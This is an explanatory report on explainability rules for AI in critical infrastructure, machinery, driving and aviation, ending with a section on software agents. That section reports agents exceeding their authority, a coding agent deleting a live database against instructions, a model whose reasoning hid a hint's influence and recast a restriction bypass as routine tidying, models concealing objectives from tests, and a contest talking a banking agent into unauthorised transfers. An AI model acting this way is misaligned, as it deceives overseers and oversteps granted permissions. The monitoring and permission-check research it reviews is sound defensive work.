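Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation, but not where AI protects critical infrastructure. Under the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

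The article exempts systems under point 2 of Annex III. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, these are safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

A resident whose cellar floods because the water company's system missed a burst pipe therefore cannot use Article 86 to find out why. She can complain to the market surveillance authority if she has grounds to think somebody broke the Act. The company's staff must still get output they can interpret, because the exception does not affect Articles 13 and 14. An emergency patient whom a hospital's system put at the back of the queue could, however, ask the hospital for the main elements of its decision, because Annex III also lists systems that rank emergency patients.

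This division makes some sense. The patient may be able to point to a wrong reading and get a better place in the queue. The resident mainly needs to know whether the limit on missed bursts was adequate and whether the system kept to it. Even without the exception, Article 86 would not entitle her to that information, because it covers decisions about a person, and a pump that keeps running is hardly a decision about her. But the provider keeps its test thresholds in technical documentation for the authorities, so she has to rely on the authorities to question the limit.

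Even where Article 86 applies, it does not require a deployer to explain how a model works internally. A hospital could say that the system ranked the patient low, that a nurse reviewed the ranking, and that normal breathing and blood pressure were the main reasons. A feature attribution might help the hospital prepare that answer, but the article's wording does not require one.

The start date of this right is less clear than the others. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the Act as it stood before the amendment, gives 2 August 2026. If that date still stands, the right to an explanation will apply sixteen months before the duties that would give a deployer most of the information needed for that explanation.

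### Machinery that learns

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, comes closest to requiring both pre-set criteria and explanations. It covers safety functions whose behaviour evolves through learning.

A warehouse robot might stop when anybody comes within 1.5 m and learn faster routes as it works. The manufacturer must set the limits of the robot's safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard. The robot may learn a quicker route to the loading bay, but it may not cut its stopping distance to 0.5 m to save time. The manufacturer must also ensure that the robot never acts beyond its defined task and movement space, and that nothing prevents it from stopping once it has received a stop command.

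The regulation requires an independent body to assess machine-learning components that carry out safety functions, so the manufacturer cannot certify its own choice of 1.5 m. The regulation does not specify whether 1.5 m is the right distance.

Two duties concern explanation. Where relevant, a machine that learns must communicate to operators what it is going to do and why, in a form they can understand. The manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on the safety-related decision process of software that performs a safety function, and to keep those data for a year.

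The data kept under the second duty serve only to show a national authority, after a reasoned request, that the machine conforms to the rules. The duty does not give a worker injured by the robot a right to the data. The record also need not explain how the software reached its decision. For example, "Person at 1.4 m, stop command sent" records a safety-related decision, and an inspector can compare it with the 1.5 m limit without knowing how the vision software recognised the person.

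The first duty is more demanding because explaining "why" means giving a reason. If the robot's planner follows written rules, it can report the rule it applied. If a neural network chose the route, the reason the robot displays could be as unfaithful as any other post hoc explanation. The manufacturer can give more reliable reasons by keeping the safety limit outside the network, which the rule against learned changes to safety settings already encourages.

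### Automated driving

Some UN rules for road vehicles contain numerical requirements. UN Regulation No. 157 governs automated lane keeping, the motorway function whose narrow operational design domain Delseny and colleagues described. Under the original 2020 version, a driver could switch the function on only by a deliberate action, while belted into the driver's seat and able to take over. The system's self-checks also had to find no fault, and its event recorder had to be working.

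Once active, the car had to keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead. At 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the gap was 1.6 seconds:

16.7 × 1.6 ≈ 26.7 m

The regulation also specified which collisions the system had to avoid when a slower vehicle cut in. If v is the difference in speed, the system had to prevent a crash whenever the time to collision was more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and the 0.35 is a delay in seconds before braking. Suppose the other car is 10 m/s slower. Braking at 6 m/s² removes that difference while the gap closes by 10²/12 ≈ 8.3 m. At the initial closing speed, the gap would close by that distance in 0.83 seconds. Adding the delay gives 1.18 seconds. If the other driver leaves more time than that, and has been visibly moving across for at least 0.72 seconds, the manufacturer cannot excuse a collision.

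The formula has the same structure as the shuttle's stopping-distance rule, but a regulator wrote this one and every manufacturer had to comply with it. An inspector can test compliance on a track.

The regulation also separates a planned handover from an emergency. When the system reaches the end of its domain or detects a fault, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request, and slows down at no more than about 4 m/s². At 60 km/h, the car covers 167 m in those ten seconds. By comparison, Uber's test car in Tempe gave its operator a fifth of a second's warning. If a collision is imminent, the system brakes at once without waiting for the driver.

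A recorder logs events such as activation, takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres. The driver receives signals about what the system is doing and what to do. The driver has ten seconds to respond to a takeover request, and does not need a feature attribution to know this.

In 2022, the UN amended the regulation to allow automatic lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h, at which a vehicle travels 361 m in ten seconds. The UN's 2026 global regulation on automated driving covers far more varied traffic and relies on the manufacturer's safety case instead. This is reasonable, since nobody could write a cut-in formula for every street, but it leaves the manufacturer to define and justify much of what the regulator fixed for motorways.

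### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA covers explanation in more detail than these laws do. Its *Concept Paper* Issue 02 (March 2024) gives guidance for machine learning that assists people or shares tasks with them. The guidance is not binding, but in its AI roadmap EASA reports applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

In Issue 02, EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes two types by audience. "Development & post-ops" explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who need a detailed view of the model to find bias, locate weak areas and reconstruct accidents. Operational explainability is for pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance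 engineers, who need enough information to use the system, anticipate what it will do and judge whether an output is appropriate.

The same explanation method can serve both engineers and pilots. EASA distinguishes explanations of a whole model from explanations of one output, and lists saliency maps and local approximations among the methods for explaining one output. A saliency map might help an engineer find out why a camera system mistook a taxiway for a runway. It could help pilots only if they had time to look at it and knew how to read it.

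In EASA's scheme, the applicant has to begin with "learning assurance", the evidence that the system meets its requirements and performs adequately on data it has not seen. Explanation comes later because EASA considers explainability impractical without confidence in that performance.

EASA also counts monitoring against operating limits as part of explainability. The applicant should design the system to check three things as it runs:

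- whether its inputs are within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution
- whether its outputs are within the specified performance limits
- whether its confidence in those outputs is as high as specified

A monitor that checked only the range of inputs would have missed the shuttle's winter problem, because only the share of dark crossings changed.

An aircraft manufacturer might approve a landing aid for visibility above 5 km. If fog reduces visibility to 3 km, the aid's monitor detects this and warns the crew. The warning explains why they should stop relying on the aid, but its usefulness comes from the 5 km limit, set before the flight. EASA's objectives are for crews to have procedures for such warnings and to receive them early enough to act. The monitor informs the crew, who then take the corrective action. A monitor that disconnected the aid by itself would go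 further than these objectives.

The label matters because two applicants could both call their systems explainable when one has a tested monitor and the other has only saliency maps. Someone who reads only "explainable" in a brochure will miss this difference, which an assessor will see in the individual objectives.

EASA accepts that an end user may not need a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation, and that a long one is of little use to someone who cannot absorb it. It would have some explanations come before the action. If a system can lower the undercarriage, for example, the crew should know beforehand, because doing so changes how the aircraft flies. EASA calls what a pilot learns about a system before the flight "latent explainability", and expects the pilot to use it to interpret what the system does.

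EASA suggests that users may accept less detail if they trust the system and want more if they distrust it. This advice is questionable, because a pilot who trusts a faulty system too much would then see the least evidence that it is wrong. In Wang and colleagues' study, drivers' trust rose when they saw the planned path of a car that was failing, which suggests that trust is a poor guide to how much detail to show someone.

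EASA wants recordings good enough for investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and the system's exchanges with the crew. An airborne system needs to store them in memory that can survive a crash. Investigators used records of this kind to explain the accidents in Tempe and San Francisco. EASA also expects the manufacturer to look for gradual changes in the system's inputs, which may reveal, before anyone is hurt, that the system's assumptions no longer hold.

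EASA withholds permission where the evidence is not yet good enough. Aviation software has assurance levels, the highest being A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Issue 02 initially excludes machine learning from airborne items at levels A and B, because no methods yet exist for meeting some of the hardest objectives at those levels. Systems that learn from unlabelled data may initially be used only at level D. These authorisation conditions apply to whole classes of components, so an explanation of a single output cannot satisfy them.

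### When nobody is on board to read

EASA has since begun to turn the guidance into rules. Its proposal NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the section of the AI Act containing Articles 9, 13, 14 and 15. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it will classify systems by their level of authority and also adjust assurance requirements to safety impact. A second proposal is meant to connect these general specifications to existing aviation law.

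On 3 June 2026, EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to "advanced automation", and opened it for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. Under Issue 02's classification, a fully autonomous system has no end user, so EASA saw no need for operational explanations for such a system. Engineers and investigators would still need explanations of it.

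mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog, summarises the opening chapters of the draft and reports that EASA proposes two ways of keeping such a system under human oversight, as Article 14 requires. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts her. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors it in place of a person.

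If that account is right, delegated oversight looks much like runtime assurance. Engineers would have to specify in advance what the independent system monitors and when it intervenes, because a machine cannot tell from an explanation that something is wrong unless somebody has defined what counts as wrong. Remote oversight also needs such criteria, but at an earlier stage, to trigger the alert.

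mefby reports that the draft also treats the declared operating domain as a substitute for the missing chain from requirements to code. An assessor who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least establish that it occurred within the conditions the system was designed for. This works only if the applicant defines those conditions well. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint that proposes a method for defining them, notes that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to do so.

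### No test of faithfulness

The AI Act contains no test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, object that Article 14 requires overseers to be able to "correctly interpret" an output but sets no threshold for the explanation's fidelity and no method of verifying it. They argue that, on a permissive reading, a provider could comply by supplying saliency maps. They doubt such maps because networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. A single neuron may therefore respond to several unrelated things, so showing which neurons were active does not establish what the network was using them for.

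EASA's guidance has a similar gap. Issue 02 includes an objective that the applicant should ensure that each explanation relevant to the user's task is valid. It suggests means of compliance for many of its other objectives, but not for this one.

Regulators have reasons to leave the wording open. EASA notes that explanation methods are still being researched and that the ones it lists apply mainly to computer vision networks. It expects better practice to emerge and allow more specific objectives. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes the agency's aim of a "flexible and solid foundation" that can adapt as technology changes. If lawmakers had required saliency maps by name in 2024, companies might now be producing them for systems that handle no images. A controller with an hour to reroute traffic also needs a different explanation from a pilot with three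 seconds to act, so a single rule on content would serve one of them badly.

This is a good argument for letting companies choose the method, but a weaker one for leaving out the test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets companies choose how to derive a reactor's trip setting, but endorses a definite standard for the errors. A regulator could treat explanations the same way. The water company's provider could choose any display, but would have to set in advance how often trained staff must recognise a wrong burst prediction and how often they may reject a correct one, and then measure both.

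Article 9 requires tests to show that the system complies with its whole section of the Act, including Article 14. A supervisor could therefore argue that "correctly interpret" in Article 14 needs a metric and a threshold defined in advance, like any other requirement. This argument also answers part of Seth and Sankarapu's objection, because an explanation that regularly misleads the overseers does not enable them to interpret anything correctly. But only a test can show that an explanation misleads them, and the text does not clearly oblige a provider to run one.

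Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks on AI, and argue that such instruments increasingly take for granted evidence that outside assessors cannot get. Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that concealed an objective during tests would produce the same results as a model that had none, so good results cannot establish the claim. They propose that regulators limit the weight they give to such results and add evidence from inside the model. In one study they cite, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. That study required access to the model's internals, which independent assessors do not normally have.

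They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrow, well-specified properties. Whether a car keeps 26.7 m from the one in front is one such property, so their complaint does not extend to every pre-set criterion. They also acknowledge that their ratings of the 21 instruments depend on a judgement about how much access an assessor should normally expect.

The table sets out what the main instruments require. The entries for lane keeping describe the original 2020 rules.

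| Instrument | Fixed before operation | What must be explainable, and to whom | What stops the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Test metrics and thresholds, which the provider chooses | Outputs, to the deployer and its overseers; main elements of a decision, to affected people, except for critical infrastructure | A person with a stop control; fail-safe plans are optional |
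| EU Machinery Regulation | Limits of safety functions; permitted task and movement space | Planned actions, to operators; records of safety decisions, to national authorities on request | Safety functions that learning may not weaken; stop commands |
| EASA Issue 02 (guidance) | Operational design domain; limits on performance and confidence | The model, to engineers, certifiers and investigators; outputs, to crews and controllers | The user, after a warning from the monitor |
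| UN Regulation No. 157 | Permitted roads and speeds; following distance; cut-in formula | System status, to the driver; logged events, to investigators | Driver takeover, a minimum risk manoeuvre or emergency braking |

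## Software agents: stated reasons and permission checks

The machines in the regulations above have a known set of controls. A car can steer, brake and accelerate, and engineers can calculate how far it could travel at most in a tenth of a second, which is what makes runtime assurance possible. A *software agent* is a language model connected to other programs so that it can act as well as answer. It acts by producing a *tool call*, a structured request such as "set pump 3 to 4.2 bar", which ordinary software then carries out. If its tools include a command line, the agent can do almost anything that a person logged in to the same account could do, and nobody can list those actions in advance.

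Engineers do not need a separate method to explain a software agent's actions, because the model writes a fluent explanation for any action it proposes. An agent with access to a hospital's prescribing system could wrongly change a patient's dose, and one that updates benefit claims could wrongly stop a family's income. A busy member of staff might approve either action because the stated reason sounded sensible. In 2026, developers reported several cases of agents exceeding the authority people had given them.

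### Whether stated reasoning is faithful

Many current models write out reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they give an answer. People read it as an explanation of the answer, although it is not strictly post hoc because it comes first. Researchers usually test its faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint pointing to a different answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

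In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. In those cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model. How the developer had trained the model affected this rate more than the model's size did.

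How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. When the hint appealed to the models' tendency to agree with the user, they acknowledged it 53.9 per cent of the time. Young also cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time.

Overseers often see only the final answer, which is even less informative. In a keyword count, Young found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning passages but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. A short answer leaves out most of the working anyway, so the count is not enough to establish that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it, as Young suggests. All these percentages also depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276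 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Checking for mentions can also mislead in the other direction, because a model may mention a hint that had no effect. The experiments used three fairly small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether the written steps contributed to the answer. It helps less if a hospital wants to know whether a sentence in an outsider's email changed the agent's decision about a dose, because an account that omits the email leaves out what the hospital needs to know, even if every step in it is genuine.

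Another difficulty is that a model may settle on an answer early and keep writing. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study that found this by examining models' internal activity and called the remaining text "Reasoning Theater".

### What OpenAI reported about its own model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a broader test of the company's flagship model, released in September 2026. Once Astra has finished a task, testers question another model, called the monitor, about how Astra behaved. They might ask whether a hint they had added changed the answer. The testers let the monitor see only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor detects with the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that flagged everything would score zero.

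Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions. But at most reasoning lengths, Astra's reasoning was less revealing than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter passages that leave out the evidence a monitor needs, including more passages that are empty or nearly empty. The gap between the two models narrowed when Astra wrote more.

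In two of the tests, longer reasoning did not close the gap. One test added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what OpenAI describes as an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than its predecessor's did, which OpenAI counts as a clear improvement. In the other test, which used impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while the older model more plainly described it as bypassing a restriction.

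The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra and estimated that, without writing any reasoning, the model could solve about half of competition maths problems that take people 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the estimate is roughly right, an agent can now do much more work without a written record of its reasoning. Outside users receive summaries of the model's reasoning, but the institute found that up to 80 per cent of these were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

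OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, with roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. It also concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. OpenAI's account of the decline is more credible because the company had a commercial reason to play it down.

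An agent's stated reasoning, like explanations of the shuttle's classifier, is more useful for refusing an action than for approving it. If an agent writes that it intends to get around a limit, an overseer should stop it.

### Checking permission before the call

*Pre-action authorisation* decides whether a tool call may go ahead without relying on the agent's reasons. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, sets out a version in which the checking software contains no language model and always gives the same result for the same inputs. It works as follows:

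1. The agent proposes a call, and the software that runs the agent holds it.
2. The checker reads the agent's "passport", a signed record of its identity, the functions it may use and its limits. If the passport is invalid or does not list the function, the checker denies the call.
3. The checker looks up the written rules for that function. If it cannot find them, it denies the call.
4. It compares the settings in the call with the rules and denies any call that breaks one.
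5. If the call needs a person's approval, the checker escalates it. Otherwise it allows the call.
6. It signs a record of the call and the result.

A water company might give an agent a passport that lets it run pumps 1 to 4 at outlet pressures between 3.0 and 5.0 bar. The rules might require a pressure reading less than a minute old, and the duty engineer's approval for any change of more than 0.3 bar. Suppose pump 3 is running at 4.0 bar.

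| Proposed call | Pressure reading | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump 3 to 4.2 bar | 10 seconds old | Allow | Within every limit |
| Pump 3 to 4.4 bar | 10 seconds old | Escalate | The change exceeds 0.3 bar |
| Pump 3 to 5.2 bar | 10 seconds old | Deny | Above the 5.0 bar limit |
| Pump 6 to 4.2 bar | 10 seconds old | Deny | Pump 6 is not in the passport |
| Pump 3 to 4.2 bar | None | Deny | The checker cannot make the check |

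The agent may add that residents of Hill Street have complained about low pressure. That might be true and might even justify 5.2 bar, but no reason the agent gives can raise the limit. The passport also restricts the agent to the functions on its list, so nobody has to foresee everything else it might try.

Denying a call leaves the pump as it was, which may not be safe during a large fire, so the company has to give the duty engineer a way to change the pressure without the agent.

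Uchibeke tested the method in a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Under permissive rules, 74.6 per cent of 788 attempts succeeded, compared with none of 879 under strict rules. However, the strict rules permitted the agent no functions and set its spending limit at zero. The result is good evidence that talking to the model did not change the checker's decision, but it does not show how well the method protects an agent that has to do useful work. Contestants also chose how strict a level to attempt. Uchibeke founded the company that runs the contest and develops the software.

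The checker's median decision took 53 milliseconds, not counting network delay, which is quick enough for a pump. Uchibeke had specified the escalation step but not yet built it into the reference version.

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, proposes a similar boundary with three possible results, permit, defer or deny, and ties each permission to one exact action. The software converts differently worded versions of a call into a standard form and issues a signed permit for that form only. The tool rejects any call without a matching permit, and the permit becomes invalid if the rules or the state of the system change. If the engineer approves 4.4 bar at 9.00, but a valve closes at 9.10 and the pressure starts to rise, the approval no longer applies and the agent has to ask again.

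In Fatmi's tests on a single computer, the system denied or deferred the action in all 200 simulated timeouts and shutdowns. Fatmi, who works for the company behind the system, deliberately leaves out any judgement of whether an action is wise, so a permitted call can still be a mistake. The pump therefore also needs a mechanical relief valve.

### Turning an explanation into claims that software can check

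A permission check of this kind does not use the agent's explanation. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, suggest using the explanation without assuming it is true. The agent must fill in a form stating what it intends to do, to which target, within what bounds, under which rule, and whether the request depends on untrusted material such as an outside email. Software then compares each entry with records that the agent does not control.

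For the pump, those records might include a work order to raise pump 3 to no more than 4.5 bar. The agent states that it will go no higher than 4.3 bar, and its call asks for 4.2. For a numerical limit, the method requires

amount in the call ≤ amount the agent claims ≤ amount the work order permits

Since 4.2 ≤ 4.3 ≤ 4.5, the claim passes. If the agent claimed 4.3 bar but its call specified 4.4, the software would deny the call, even though 4.4 is within the work order. It would also deny the call if the form named pump 3 and the call named pump 2, or if the agent left out the outside email that prompted the call. A person reviews cases where there is uncertainty or missing evidence.

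An agent's explanation can never give it extra permission. The ordinary permission check, the check of the explanation's claims and the controls on the action's effects each return allow, review or deny, and the software applies the strictest result. If a person approves a call after review, the software must look up all the facts again before the call runs.

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, including 96 in which the records directly contradicted the claims or the call. They compared their full method with three weaker ones.

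| What the software required | Contradictions allowed, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Any written justification | 60 |
| A form with every field filled in correctly | 55 |
| A form whose target and amounts match the call | 35 |
| A form whose entries also match independent records | 0 |

The first row is the most useful for judging stated reasons. When a justification was required, 36 contradictions were stopped, all because those calls used high-risk tools that already went to a person for review, and none because of the text of the justification.

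The zero in the last row shows that the program does what Zhu and Wang designed it to do, but not how many real mistakes it would catch. They wrote the scenarios, and the rules that defined the right result in each one were the same rules that the software applied. Both authors disclose that they work for Accentrust, a company with an interest in the software that the method works with. They have not released their code or data.

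They also asked four language models, hosted by an outside company, to fill in the form for 12 invented tasks. The models reached the specified result in 71 of 96 first attempts and, after feedback on their errors, in 66 of 96. They repaired a deliberately faulty form in 19 of 32 attempts. Some models often produced forms that the software could not read, and one model accounted for all 21 failures of the outside service. The software permitted none of the 64 attempted actions that it should have denied. The errors therefore made the system less useful but not less safe, although a reviewer would have to deal with many unreadable forms.

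In a further test based on a public set of attacks on banking agents, existing controls sent all 12 attacks to a person for review. The new check denied them outright instead. That would save a reviewer some work, but the check blocked nothing that would otherwise have run.

The method's main attraction is that even a false explanation can be useful, because each entry can be checked against someone else's records. The method therefore depends on those records being correct. If an employee typed 5.4 bar into the work order instead of 4.5, the agent's claims could match the work order perfectly despite the error.

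### How far to automate an action

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five properties for deciding which calls an agent may make alone and which need approval. *Consequence* is how bad the harm would be if the action were wrong. *Reversibility* is whether people can undo the action, and how fast. *Time-criticality* compares the time available with the time a competent person needs to review the action. *Verifiability* is whether something independent of the agent can check the result. *Adversarial exposure* is whether an attacker could influence the information the agent acts on.

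| How far the machine may go | Main conditions | Ghanem's example |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | Mild consequences, quick to undo, easy to verify, little exposure to attackers | Removing duplicate security alerts |
| Acts within limits set in advance; a person can halt it and audits a sample | Reversible or verifiable, and too urgent for individual review | Blocking a network address for a fixed time |
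| Acts after a person approves each action | Severe or hard to undo, with time for review | Adding code that controls logins |
| Only advises | Hard to verify, and either severe or exposed to attackers | Interpreting odd behaviour in a control system |

Ghanem reserves some decisions for people in every case, including any change to the limits in an agent's passport, since an agent that could edit its own limits could remove them.

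Ghanem gives reversibility the most weight and cites a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction not to make changes. The company reversed the deletion by restoring the data from a stored copy.

A second language model may be a poor independent check if it shares training data with the first. Ghanem measures this with a ratio:

ρ = share of all outputs that are faulty and get past the checker / (share that are faulty × share of other faults that the checker misses)

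Suppose an agent proposes a dangerous setting in 2 per cent of its calls, and the checking model misses 10 per cent of the dangerous settings that engineers wrote to test it. If the two models failed independently, 0.2 per cent of calls would be dangerous and pass the check. If the checker misses 40 per cent of the agent's own dangerous settings, 0.8 per cent of calls are dangerous and pass. The ratio of the actual rate to the rate expected under independence, ρ, is then 4, whereas a value of 1 would indicate independence. A pressure gauge and a fixed limit do not share the models' training, so they are better checks on the pump, at least for the faults they can detect.

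The five properties are sensible, but "severe" and "quick" still need numbers, which Ghanem leaves to each organisation. Ghanem has not tested the scheme. It was written for software security, and Ghanem warns that physical systems need separate treatment because people often cannot undo their effects. If the water company raised the pressure by mistake, it could lower it again, but that would not repair a burst main.

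### Harmful sequences and tired reviewers

A checker that examines one call at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. Suppose the agent is allowed to raise pump 3 by 0.2 bar without approval. Five such calls would take the pressure from 4.0 to 5.0 bar without the duty engineer seeing a request. A single rise of 0.4 bar would have needed her approval. Uchibeke acknowledges this problem and describes a draft of the next version that keeps running totals. A rule limiting unapproved changes to 0.3 bar in any hour would stop the agent at its second call.

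Running totals do not help when the steps are of different types. A hospital may let an agent read patient records and send email. Each call can be within its limits while the two together disclose a patient's diagnosis to a stranger. The hospital can write a rule against that combination once someone has identified it, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of tools, and the work may be spread over several agents with separate passports.

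Escalating more calls adds to reviewers' workload. If an agent makes 2,000 calls a day and the checker escalates one in five, a reviewer who spends a minute on each escalated call needs six hours and forty minutes a day. Ghanem cites research showing that people who supervise a usually reliable machine, including experts, stop checking it properly, and that training does little to prevent this. Zhu and Wang add that marking a form as verified may make a reviewer more confident even when the records behind it are wrong.

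Ghanem therefore predicts that, at high volume, auditing a sample of actions taken within firm limits will catch more errors than approving every action. Nobody has yet tested this for agents. An auditor who examines one call in twenty has a 5 per cent chance of seeing any particular dangerous call, and sees it only after it has run. Sampling therefore suits recurring, reversible faults, such as a network address blocked by mistake, much better than a single fatal dose.

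For calls that need a person's approval, Ghanem, like Hatherley and colleagues, wants reviewers to record their own judgement first. The organisation should also insert known bad calls into the queue and count how many its reviewers catch. A water company that did this with its duty engineers would learn whether their approval protected anyone, and could escalate fewer calls if it did not.
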